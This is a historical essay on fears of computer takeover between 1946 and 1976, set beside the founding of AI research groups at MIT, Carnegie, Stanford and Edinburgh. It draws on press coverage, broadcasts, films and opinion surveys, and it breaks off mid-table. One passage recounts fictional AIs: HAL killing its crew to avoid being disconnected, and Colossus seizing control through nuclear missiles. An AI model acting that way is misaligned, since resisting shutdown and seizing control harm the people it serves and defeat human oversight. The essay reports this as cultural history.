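# Fear of Computer Takeover and the Founding of University AI Research Groups, 1946–1976

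## The fears, the research groups and the dates

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. It became an academic field between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s, largely through small research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, Stanford University and the University of Edinburgh. Over roughly the same period, starting with the first public showing of a large electronic computer in 1946, journalists, film-makers, politicians and some scientists asked whether such machines would dominate people. Some of the same people were involved in both the research and the public debate. This overlap doesn't show that the fears led to the research groups or the reverse, and the evidence on that question is patchy.

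### Computers and their users, 1946 to the early 1960s

John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert unveiled ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania on 14 February 1946. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 14th*, it did 5,000 operations a second, a thousand times as many as its contemporaries, and it weighed 30 tons, used 18,000 vacuum tubes and took up more than 1,500 square feet. The name stood for Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer. Communications of the ACM's *ENIAC Turns 75* notes that "computers" still meant people who did calculations at the time. Newspapers preferred "electronic brain", and the phrase remained in use for ENIAC's successors into the 1960s. In 1951 the US Census Bureau received one of these successors, UNIVAC I, and soon used it to tabulate part of the 1950 census. The Bureau's *UNIVAC I* calls it the first successful civilian computer.

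American campuses had only 40 computers in 1957, according to History of Information's *There are Forty Computers on American University Campuses*. MIT opened its Computation Center that year with a computer from IBM. In the early 1960s, MIT had the computer for one eight-hour shift, some 40 other New England colleges and universities shared a second, and IBM kept the third, according to Walden and Van Vleck (2011), in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*. Operators also had to interrupt whatever was running when a request came in to calculate handicaps for yacht races that IBM's president entered. Users punched their programs onto cards, handed them in and waited for a printout. The machine ran one job at a time, and most programs needed several submissions before they worked. The IBM 7094 that MIT was using by 1963 cost about $3.5 million and had about 150 kilobytes of main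 memory (about 32,000 words of 36 bits).

Business and government had many more machines. Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) lists 7,312 general-purpose computers from American manufacturers in service at the end of 1961, along with 7,141 card calculators and other limited devices. Most of the general-purpose machines were small, but AI researchers wanted the biggest. IBM had delivered only 125 of its large 7090s, which rented for about $64,000 a month each. Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, from the mid-1960s, describes computers at work in air-conditioned rooms, "for the most part, unseen by the public". So most people with an opinion about computers had probably never used one, and got their ideas from an employer, a newspaper or a film.

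### Three fears

In October 1964 the business magazine Fortune published *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which divided the public's worries into three kinds and sorted them better than most later histories have.

The first is job fear, the fear that machines will put people out of work on a large scale. Burck associated it with columnists and commentators and thought it wrong because he believed computers would sustain economic growth. The second is the fear that computers will grow so intelligent, and even creative, that they push people into "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role". Burck's wording describes only inferiority, whereas takeover fear in the full sense is the fear that machines will surpass people and then come to control or dominate them. Burck's remaining category is delegation fear, the fear that people will hand machines decisions they ought to make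 themselves, including moral and social ones. The usual examples were modest. David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, whose article in Science Burck discusses, imagined officials who let a computer plot the route of a new highway from physical factors alone and so overlook the ugliness it might create.

Burck assumed that a machine with more brainpower than people would also have better judgement. There would then be no harm in letting it decide, so he thought delegation fear would no longer matter if takeover fear came true. In the same article, the psychologist Ulric Neisser gives a reason to doubt that greater brainpower brings better judgement about what people want, because a computer's intelligence has no emotional basis and pursues one goal at a time. He thought this did no harm in technical work but a great deal in social or military decisions. On this view, people should worry about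 delegation because the machine lacks something, whereas takeover fear assumes that it will have too much ability. A program that beat the world chess champion would therefore have increased mainly takeover fear, and a crude program in charge of missile warnings would have increased mainly delegation fear.

Writers of the time seldom separated the three fears. In the spring of 1961 Life magazine ran a long feature by Warren R. Young called "The Machines Are Taking Over". The extracts in Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* begin with jobs, including a forecast that computers would make middle management obsolete, and end with a joke in which a programmer asks a computer whether there is a God and gets the answer "THERE IS NOW". Nine years later Life returned to the subject with *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a report on a mobile robot at the Stanford Research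 Institute. It covered all three fears within a few pages: masses of people succumbing to "the diseases of leisure", diplomats and generals who leave their judgements to computers, and computers that might keep the human race "as pets". In Darrach's account, delegation leads to takeover because a country cannot safely switch off a system that runs its defences. Burck argued instead that computers depend on people.

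Historians face the same difficulty. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats factory automation, the hydrogen bomb, intelligent computers in films and the critic Lewis Mumford's "megamachine" as parts of one change in how people saw machines. This is reasonable in a study of a decade's mood. But Mumford's megamachine was a system of technology and bureaucracy in which people lose their independence to an organisation, so someone could dread it without believing that a computer would ever think.

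This matters for any claim that "fear rose" or "fear fell". If a researcher counts 20 alarmed magazine articles about computers in one year and 40 in the next, and all of the additional 20 are about layoffs, then job fear has risen and takeover fear has not. Similarly, a fall in articles about layoffs could hide a growing number about intelligent machines. Each fear is also tied to different news. Unemployment figures bear on job fear, demonstrations of clever programs on takeover fear, and the purchase of computers by governments and armies on fear of delegation. A combined count of articles cannot be compared with any of these.

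### The name and the people

The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from 31 August 1955, when four men asked for support for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study by ten people. They based it on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and small for some of this, but that the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of them. The proposal lists self-improvement, which later became central to arguments about takeover, as a topic worth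 studying and expresses no alarm about it.

The term "artificial intelligence" covered less than the earlier talk of thinking machines. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949) had counted any device that handled information flexibly as a thinking machine, a standard ENIAC already met. According to "Conjoined Twins," a historical column in *Communications of the ACM*, AI researchers counted only tasks that were hard to program, such as learning or using language, as thought. The column also treats the name as a brand that helped researchers at a few elite institutions win support. John McCarthy, who chose the name, later said he wanted to keep clear of cybernetics and its founder, Norbert Wiener. Burck reported in 1964 that many researchers "shudder" at the phrase because its human overtones upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain. British researchers often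 said "machine intelligence" instead.

Nine people recur in the evidence, and two of them were well known before the field had a name. Alan Turing, a British mathematician, proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article in Science, quoted by Hong, he warned that people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

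McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth when he wrote the proposal. He moved to MIT and then to Stanford, started AI work at both, and designed Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers used widely. Marvin Minsky, his partner at MIT, had already built a machine that simulated how nerve cells learn, and reporters came to rely on him for bold forecasts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked from the business school at Carnegie. With J. C. Shaw of the Rand Corporation, they wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. It was an early heuristic program, meaning that it used rules of thumb to search only the promising possibilities.

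Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned to beat him, but he dismissed the idea that a machine could acquire a will of its own. Donald Michie had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war and held a post in surgical science at Edinburgh when he started the group there. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation. He later expressed a fear of delegation in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which argues that people should never give certain decisions to computers.

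### What happened when

Here, a university AI group means a standing academic group with its own staff and money for AI. The founding dates of such groups are less certain than they look. McCarthy (1979) says in *History of Lisp* that he and Minsky started MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project in the fall of 1958. Some later accounts give 1959, but the project's Memo No. 1, listed in the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family*, is dated September 1958, which should settle the question. McCarthy had moved to Stanford by 1962 and set up a project there, but its laboratory had no permanent home until 1966. Carnegie's group has no clear founding date. Newell and Simon were writing AI programs there from the mid-1950s, and they helped found the university's computer science department in 1965.

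The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* traces the university's AI research to a small group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square in 1963. According to Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, the group became the Experimental Programming Unit in 1965, and the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception followed in 1966.

On the public side, the 1958 entry refers to reports on the perceptron, a machine by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to sort images. One report, in the New York Times of 13 July, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The contents page of Life (1970) dates the robot article to 20 November.

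| Year | Public events | Institutional events |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Mauchly and Eckert unveil ENIAC | |
| 1955 | | Dartmouth proposal introduces the name "artificial intelligence" |
| 1956 | | Dartmouth summer workshop |
| 1958 | Newspapers report on the perceptron | McCarthy and Minsky start the MIT project |
| 1960 | Wiener's warning appears in Science | |
| 1961 | Life: "The Machines Are Taking Over" | |
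| 1962 | | McCarthy is at Stanford by this year and sets up an AI project |
| 1963 | | Michie starts the Edinburgh group |
| 1964 | Fortune: "Will the computer outwit man?" | |
| 1965 | | Carnegie and Stanford set up computer science departments |
| 1966 | | Stanford AI laboratory gets a home; Edinburgh forms its department |
| 1968 | The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* | |
| 1970 | The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*; Life on the robot Shaky | |
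| 1973 | | Britain's Science Research Council publishes the Lighthill report on AI |
| 1976 | Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* | |

The Life feature of 1961 and the Fortune article cannot have prompted the MIT project, which was already running, and *2001* came out after all four groups had begun. Talk of electronic brains could have influenced the founders, since it was more than a decade old by 1958 and they had known it since early in their careers. Simon first learned about computers from Berkeley's *Giant Brains*, according to Communications of the ACM. The laboratories could also have influenced the press. Burck's article relies on Samuel, Newell, Simon and Minsky, and Darrach attributes the most frightening lines in his article to Minsky.

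Three questions remain that the dates cannot answer and that require the other evidence. Did fear of takeover, as distinct from fears about jobs and delegation, rise and then fall, and by how much? Was it connected with the founding of the groups, either as a cause or as a result? How large was the gap between what people claimed the machines could do and what they could actually do?

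## What newspapers, films and public hearings show

Most of the evidence about fear of computer takeover before 1970 comes from journalists, broadcasters and film-makers. There is so much of it that it is easy to misuse. A dozen alarming quotations from 25 years of newspapers can make the public seem frightened in any period. This material is good evidence of what editors and producers showed the public and what they thought would interest people, but much weaker evidence of what people believed.

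### The ENIAC headlines of 1946

ENIAC was introduced to the public in stages, though its debut is usually dated 14 February 1946. Reporters watched a demonstration at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School on 1 February but held the story. Newspapers printed it on 15 February, and according to the Computer History Museum's *The New York Times ENIAC article* it made the front page of the New York Times. At the formal dedication that evening, about 50 scientists and mathematicians had dinner, then walked over to see what Time's *Eniac* calls the "latest and greatest mechanical brain".

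The main study of the coverage, *ENIAC* (1995) by the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin, puts the press conference on "Saturday, February 14" and the stories in the Sunday papers. But the 14th was a Thursday, and Martin's own clippings carry Friday's date. The mistake may come from a War Department (1946) press release marked for publication on the morning of Saturday 16 February. It does little harm to the study, but the real sequence matters because it gave reporters two weeks and an official text to work from. Their headlines were therefore not a spontaneous reaction to a strange machine.

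Martin's study is a content analysis, a method that sorts and counts the words, images or themes in a set of texts. It covers 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The clippings had survived among the papers of Mauchly and another computer pioneer, John Atanasoff, in the files of a lawsuit between Sperry Rand and Honeywell, and Martin assumed that they were representative. Martin looked mainly at headlines, reasoning that casual readers get their impressions from them, and sorted the words by grammar. Nouns gave the metaphors for the machine (brain, robot, human, calculator and computer), and adjectives gave its supposed qualities (fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious). Verbs were meant to show what the machine supposedly did, as in the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin's "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", but Martin gives no separate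 results for them. The study also gives no totals, so readers cannot work out from it how common "brain" was.

Martin reprints 26 headlines from 15 February, enough for a rough count. Ten contain "brain", although "brain child" in the Baltimore Sun only means an invention. Three contain "robot", including the New York Journal-American's "robot brain", which is also among the ten. Four mention Einstein. The New York Times headline was sober ("Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering"), as was *Mathematical Marvel* (1946) in the New Zealand newspaper Press, which is outside Martin's sample.

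None of the 26 warns that ENIAC might control anybody. The most ominous word in the collection, "Frankenstein", comes from a sentence in the Los Alamos Times praising the machine's speed and freedom from mistakes. In the Associated Press report, transcribed in the blog post *ENIAC 75* (2021), "30-ton monster" refers to the machine's size. The ENIAC headlines exaggerated what the machine could do, and so may have encouraged a belief that machines would surpass people, but they show almost no sign of the fear that machines would then take control.

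Martin mostly blames the press for the exaggeration and presents the engineers as people who tried to correct it. The War Department's release, dated 30 January, makes this harder to accept. The department called ENIAC "this mathematical robot" in the third paragraph and "a giant of electronic precision" a little later. In April the trade magazine Electrical Manufacturing put both expressions into one headline. The department also wrote in the release that ENIAC "cannot do creative thinking" and that mathematicians would be needed more than ever to set up the machine's operations. It added that the calculator "frees scientific thought from the drudgery of lengthy calculating work". The Baltimore Sun attributed almost exactly those words to Mauchly, and Martin cites them as an example of a designer speaking out against the press, but the Army had written them before any headline appeared.

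Newspapers shortened the release. The Army had said that ENIAC's first problem would have taken a trained person 100 years, and that the machine had finished it in two weeks. It said two hours of that time went to electronic computing and the rest to checking the results and the operation. At least five papers ran some version of the headline "100 years of math in two hours" without mentioning the two weeks.

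IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* goes further. It argues that the engineers themselves presented ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine to impress the world with American technology, and that they hid the labour of the six women who operated it. The release supports only part of the argument, since it does not describe an autonomous machine. But it names none of the six women, although two of them, Elizabeth Snyder and Betty Jean Jennings, had written the program for the best part of the demonstration, in which ENIAC calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land.

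Later corrections failed. Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician and physicist who had tried ENIAC, described it in Nature in October 1946 as a calculating machine. The London Times then ran an article on it under the heading "An Electronic Brain". Hartree wrote to complain, and a week later the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading. At about the same time, Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research announced its own computer in a press release about a "New Automatic Brain", and American editors were soon writing about a British robot that would out-think the American one. Mauchly gave his clearest correction to a school algebra student who had written to him. He explained that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic and that bigger machines would make mathematical training more necessary, "not less". His answer was sensible, but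 a private letter can hardly have changed public opinion.

More broadly, Martin claims that the ENIAC headlines shaped how people saw computers for decades, citing surveys between 1963 and 1991 in which a significant number of respondents agreed that computers think like human beings. But Martin sampled only the headlines, not the people who read them. A respondent in 1963 might have picked up the idea from a newspaper in 1946, but also from television, an advertisement, a science fiction story or the previous week's news. Many respondents in 1991 had not been born in 1946. A proper test would compare people who had seen the coverage with people who had not, and nobody seems to have asked them at the time. Martin also cites the communication researcher Joseph Klapper, who held that the press contributes to attitudes without being their primary cause, a weaker claim that fits the evidence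 better.

### Radio and television in the 1950s

Scientists sounded calmer when they spoke for themselves. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) examines BBC radio talks about computers and brains between 1946 and 1956. The BBC usually commissioned these talks from the scientists and engineers involved and gave them about 20 minutes each, so no headline writer came between them and the audience.

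The series began in November 1946 with Sir Charles Darwin of the National Physical Laboratory, a grandson of the naturalist, who announced the laboratory's plan for a computer called the ACE. He hoped that the ACE would match "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines did, and Jones finds no anxiety in the talk. Hartree followed in December. He granted computers "a limited amount of judgement" because they could choose their next step based on an intermediate result, but he objected to the term "electronic brain", arguing that a programmer had to work out every possible course beforehand.

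Several later speakers made similar arguments. In 1950 the physicist Donald MacKay explained how computers store numbers as ones and zeros, presumably to make them sound less like minds. Jones doubts that this proved anything, since nobody then knew whether the brain's basic workings would sound any more impressive. In a talk in May 1951, Turing disagreed with the reassurances. He accepted that no existing computer was a brain, but argued that if the brain is a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. He also found the argument that computers only follow orders incomplete, because people can give an order without knowing its consequences. He acknowledged that the prospect of machines more intelligent than people was a reasonable cause of anxiety.

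Wiener, who had spoken two weeks earlier, is the only broadcaster Jones knows of who discussed what computers might do to society, and he focused on jobs. He expected the price of a controlling machine to fall to perhaps hundreds of pounds, and employers to compare that with the cost of one worker. He feared that factories would make quick fortunes for a few people while the factories' former employees had no work.

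These talks probably neither frightened nor reassured many people. Many of them went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's network for intellectual and cultural broadcasts. In 1949 a BBC committee estimated that the network had 1 percent of the domestic radio audience. The talks are better evidence of what British scientists were prepared to say in public, which was, on the whole, that there was nothing to worry about.

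American television reached far more people, and its producers thought about how viewers would react. In December 1951 the journalist Edward R. Murrow introduced Whirlwind, a computer MIT had built for the Navy, on the CBS programme *See It Now*. Murrow admitted to "considerable trepidation". The operators had the machine display "Hello Mr Murrow" on its screen. They then had it calculate what the $24 supposedly paid for Manhattan in 1626 would have grown to at 6 percent interest, which was just over $4 billion.

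The following year CBS used UNIVAC to forecast the presidential election. Sig Mickelson, its head of news and public affairs, later explained that they had decided to "humanise" the machine and treat it "semihumorously" in case viewers were not ready for so much advanced technology. The presenter Charles Collingwood therefore chatted with a device in the studio and called it impolite when it failed to answer. The device was a teletype, and UNIVAC itself was in Philadelphia. At 8:30 p.m., with about 5 percent of the vote in, UNIVAC forecast an Eisenhower landslide. The polls had suggested a much closer race, so the engineers assumed an error and kept the forecast off the air for two hours. It was within four electoral votes of the result. A viewer could have concluded that the computer was a better forecaster than the experts, or that it was unreliable. The New York Times critic Jack Gould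 found it "more of a nuisance than a help".

These programmes and the ENIAC headlines can be read as showing a public facing a kind of monster, in the sense of something on the border between two categories, here person and thing, that arouses both dread and curiosity. The idea explains why nicknames, jokes and talk of magic appear so often next to expressions of unease. Some direct support comes from Robert Emrich, who worked in computing. In 1964 he told an audience at Columbia University's engineering school that computing was like ploughing with a tiger. He was pleased as long as the tiger kept going forward, and wondered what would happen when it turned to look at him.

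The monster reading is hard to disprove. If alarm counts as a sign of fear, and a joke counts as an attempt to hide fear, every mention of a computer supports the theory. In one Bugs Bunny cartoon, Wile E. Coyote suffers each time he follows the advice of a do-it-yourself UNIVAC, and Bugs turns out to have been inside the machine writing the answers. This might be a way of coping with the threat of intelligent machines, but it could equally be just a joke, or a joke about people who believe whatever a computer tells them, which is closer to delegation fear.

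### From the perceptron to "The Machines Are Taking Over"

Press coverage of Rosenblatt's perceptron in July 1958 described a machine that would develop without human help, an idea that had been rare in 1946. On 8 July the New York Times carried a wire report from Washington in which the Navy, which was paying for the work, unveiled the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, an ordinary IBM 704 had only learned, after 50 tries, to tell marks on the left from marks on the right. The "Teaches Itself" headline appeared five days later, about a machine that Smithsonian magazine describes as a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors.

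As with ENIAC, the boldest claims came from a military sponsor and an inventor, and reporters repeated them. The Navy and Rosenblatt presented these claims as good news. But a self-aware machine that reproduces is much more like what people feared would take over than a fast calculator is, and within three years Life magazine had linked such machines to that fear.

Life's 1961 feature had the subtitle "Computers Outdo Man at His Work — and Soon May Outthink Him". In the extracts on Rough Type, Warren Young describes computers writing "passable pop songs" and "Beatnik poems", and predicts machine translation of Russian scientific and political publications. The most ominous passage is about the perceptron, which Young says was already so complex that its inventor could not predict how it would react to a new problem. An unnamed expert then reassures readers that people built all this, so "humans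 — if they take care — will remain supreme". Young calls this cheering news and immediately tells the joke about the computer that declares itself God.

The feature shows that by 1961 readers of a mass-market magazine could be expected to understand a headline about takeover. It is weaker evidence of how seriously anyone took the idea. Young describes the God story as a "macabre joke" that computer designers told among themselves, and comic writers used the subject too. Hong quotes Felicia Lamport's poem "A Sigh for Cybernetics", from the same year, as evidence of a widespread "Frankenstein's fear". The poem begins "Thinking machines are outwitting their masters, Menacing mankind with ghastly disasters" and later rhymes "misdemeanors" with "Wieners". Light verse like this is poor evidence that the population was frightened, although people do joke about things that frighten them.

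A more basic problem is that all these pieces are famous. Historians and bloggers quote them because they are striking, while ordinary computer stories go unread. To show that takeover fear peaked around 1961, someone would have to read every article about computers in a newspaper over several decades and count how many expressed it. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz did roughly this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They had people rate passages about AI in the New York Times, and recorded worry about losing control of machines separately from worry about jobs. But their articles begin in 1986. No comparable count exists for 1946 to 1976, so the apparent peaks in this period reflect which pieces later writers chose to remember.

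### Job fear before Congress

Fear of job losses left a different kind of record, because politicians took it up. A congressional subcommittee held hearings on automation in October 1955. Executives mostly told it that automation continued past mechanisation and would create work, while Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, warned that people would lose jobs unless their purchasing power grew as fast as output. But one executive, John I. Snyder, whose company U.S. Industries made automatic machinery, told senators in 1963 that automation was eliminating more than 40,000 jobs a week. President Kennedy had said in 1962 that keeping full employment while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the 1960s.

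The best-known document of the debate is "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum that a group of academics, writers and activists sent to President Johnson in March 1964. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories argued that cybernation would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Because wages could then no longer be the main way to distribute income, they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

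Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later that year. Its members included Reuther and Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), took the worry seriously but rejected the memorandum's diagnosis. The commission found that output per hour of work had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the decades before, an increase but not a revolutionary one. It concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and that unemployment had stayed high because total demand in the economy had grown too slowly. It still recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

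The official unemployment rate offers a rough check. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages, in percent of the labour force:

| 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Unemployment roughly halved while computers spread very quickly. Hong gives seven general-purpose computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The later figure probably covers more than factories, because it is close to the 1962 census total for all users, but the growth is not in doubt. The number of Americans in work rose by about 10 million between 1963 and 1969. Snyder's figure of 40,000 jobs a week may still have been right as a count of jobs lost, since it left out new ones. The figures rule out the mass unemployment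 that the memorandum predicted for the near future, but they do not prove that automation did no damage. The tax cut of 1964 and the war in Vietnam both raised demand for labour, and a national average can hide a town where the only factory has laid off half its workers.

These sources also help to separate the fear of losing jobs from the fear of computer takeover. Life's feature appeared in 1961, when unemployment was close to its highest point of the period, and much of it concerned jobs. The two films that best express the fear of takeover came out in 1968 and 1970, after work had been easy to find for several years. These few examples cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that unease about intelligent machines did not depend on unemployment.

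### HAL, Colossus and the robot Shaky

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the crew of a spaceship bound for Jupiter have handed over everything, even the air supply, to a computer called HAL 9000. A struggle for control begins after HAL reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find and learns that they are thinking of disconnecting it. HAL kills four of the five crew members before the last one shuts it down. HAL does not try to rule humanity, so *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is a clearer example of computer takeover. In that film, the American government gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles, and the computer uses them to take control of the world.

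Hong reads both films as expressions of a fear, common among critics of technology such as Mumford, that machines had escaped human control. That reading fits their plots, but it is less certain what audiences made of them, and many people must have gone to *2001* mainly to see the spaceships. Minsky advised Kubrick's production, which is one firm link between the laboratories and popular culture.

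Minsky is also central to the most disputed document of the period, Darrach's November 1970 article in Life on the robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach follows the robot down a corridor as it looks into one room after another for a platform with a block on it. The robot cannot climb onto the platform, so it finds a ramp, pushes it into place, rolls up and knocks the block off. Darrach writes that he got "gooseflesh" when he realised the robot was thinking the same thing he was. He also claims that, with the right equipment, it could explore the moon for months without a signal from Earth.

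In the passage that later writers have quoted most, Darrach has Minsky predict, "with quiet certitude", that within three to eight years there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon have powers beyond calculation. Darrach reports that other researchers thought this timetable a little hopeful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. He also mentions computer scientists who called talk of machine autonomy "cybernetic hoopla", but dismisses most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware.

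The people he wrote about were furious. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected their denials from three later books. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that Darrach had never seen the robot go down the hall. Raphael said the laboratory was switching computers throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him", and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. McCorduck also reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotations attributed to him. The historian Daniel Crevier gives a similar account, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky said the prediction was "made up".

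Other evidence partly supports Raphael. The robot-history website Cyberneticzoo has a page titled *1967* with photographs from October 1969 of the robot at the ramp and platform, so Darrach did not invent the task. But the same page quotes Raphael's own history, which dates the first version of the robot to late 1969 and the second to the end of 1971. A change of computers is quite plausible between those dates, when a 1970 visit would have taken place. Darrach could have built his scene from photographs, a film or somebody's description. He was certainly careless, since he called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey. Crevier notes that Shakey could barely get along a straight corridor, let alone explore the moon.

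The case against the Minsky quotation is good but not conclusive. The quotation is much bolder than anything Muehlhauser found in Minsky's published work of the 1960s, where the shortest timeline is "within a generation". But Minsky had an obvious interest in disowning a failed forecast, and the 1997 interview took place long after the event. The rebuttal he wrote at the time would be the best evidence, but Muehlhauser could not find a copy.

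That gap matters more for takeover fear than for the forecast, because the denials that Muehlhauser quotes in any detail concern the three-to-eight-year prediction. According to Darrach, Minsky also said that once computers got control "we might never get it back", that they might keep people as pets, and that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon officials who paid for the research. Minsky may have denied those remarks too, or he may have made them, seriously or as a joke that Darrach reported as serious. Either way, Life's readers saw a named MIT scientist predicting that machines could take over. But anyone who quotes the line about pets as Minsky's opinion in 1970 is relying on Darrach's account.

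## What opinion surveys measured

A survey that asks a representative sample whether computers will take control can measure how many people believe it, which headlines and films cannot. Later researchers treat a 1963 survey as the first about computers in the United States, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. It came 17 years after ENIAC and two years after Life's "The Machines Are Taking Over".

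### Lee's two dimensions

Robert Lee, a social psychologist at IBM, surveyed the American public in 1963 but did not publish the results until 1970, in "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution". According to *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes* (Sanvitale, 2019), Lee based the questionnaire on interviews with members of the public. Respondents reacted to short statements, for example that computers were "very important to our man-in-space program" or would bring "a better quality of life for the average man".

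Lee found that answers to the questionnaire fell along two independent dimensions, so a single scale from liking computers to disliking them could not capture people's views. One dimension was the view of the computer as a useful tool that serves human purposes. The other was the view of it as an "awesome thinking machine" that acts more or less on its own. A person's position on one did not predict their position on the other, and plenty of people could hold both views at once.

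Lee got this result from factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. In this invented example, four people rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Invented respondent | Computers help science | Computers make life better | Computers can think | Computers have no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
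| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Carol | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each person's answer about science always matches their answer about a better life. The last two statements match as well. But the answer about science does not help to predict the answer about thinking. Ann and Ben both believe that computers help science, and only Ann believes that they can think. The correlation between those two statements is zero. A factor analysis would therefore replace the four statements with two factors, which the researcher would name after reading the statements in each, perhaps "useful tool" and "thinking machine". Without Ann and Dan, everyone who liked computers as tools would deny that they think, and one factor would be enough.

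Survey statements don't always fit neatly into one factor, so factor analysis gives each statement a "loading" on each factor, which is roughly the correlation between them. In *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, Noble and O'Connor used this method in 1984 on 271 sets of answers from library users at an Australian university, with statements from Lee's survey and a later study. "Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter" had a loading of 0.61 on a factor they called distrust and only 0.06 on one they called positive acceptance. The statement that computers can make important decisions better than people had almost equal loadings on both (0.33 and 0.32), presumably because a person can welcome that idea or dread it. Noble and O'Connor also used varimax rotation, a common technique that keeps the factors uncorrelated. The factors'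 independence is therefore partly an assumption, and how cleanly the statements separate is a better test of it.

Lee's second dimension comes closest to measuring takeover fear in the early 1960s, though not very close. It concerns what people thought computers were, and someone who found them awe-inspiring could have been delighted by them. In Noble and O'Connor's data, the statements that computers "stagger your imagination" and have no limits loaded more heavily on acceptance than on distrust.

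Lee also found that people with negative attitudes to computers were more likely to believe that the "government owes everyone a comfortable life" and that business needed more government control. Sanvitale sees anti-communist thinking in this result. Lee's choice of questions may support that reading, but the correlation has a simpler explanation. People with low incomes had more reason to want help from the government and to worry about being replaced.

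### The early 1970s

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented computing associations, and Time magazine sponsored a survey of American adults. A news item in the magazine Computer, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), probably describes this survey, though its abstract names no sponsor. Some of the percentages appear in a later comparison by Ahl, in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*. Three quarters of the adults approved of using computers to store credit ratings. According to Creative Computing (1976), which ran Ahl's survey, 54 percent agreed that computers "dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number" and 40 percent disagreed. About nine in ten thought that nobody could escape the influence of computers, but this belief does not necessarily express fear. None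 of these three questions is about takeover.

Canada's Department of Communications asked the public about fear of computer takeover as part of a study of whether people would accept computer services in the home. It hired a polling firm, the Social Survey Research Centre, whose main report is *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972). Researchers first held group discussions and interviews in Toronto and Montreal in late 1970, and the worries they noted included "the overall fear of man being taken over by 'robots'". In June 1971 they gave a questionnaire to 1,030 people across Canada. These figures, in percent, come from the firm's companion volume of tables, *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1971); the remaining respondents had no opinion.

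| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will cause unemployment | 70 | 24 |
| Computers can cause serious errors because they don't take human factors into account | 69 | 19 |
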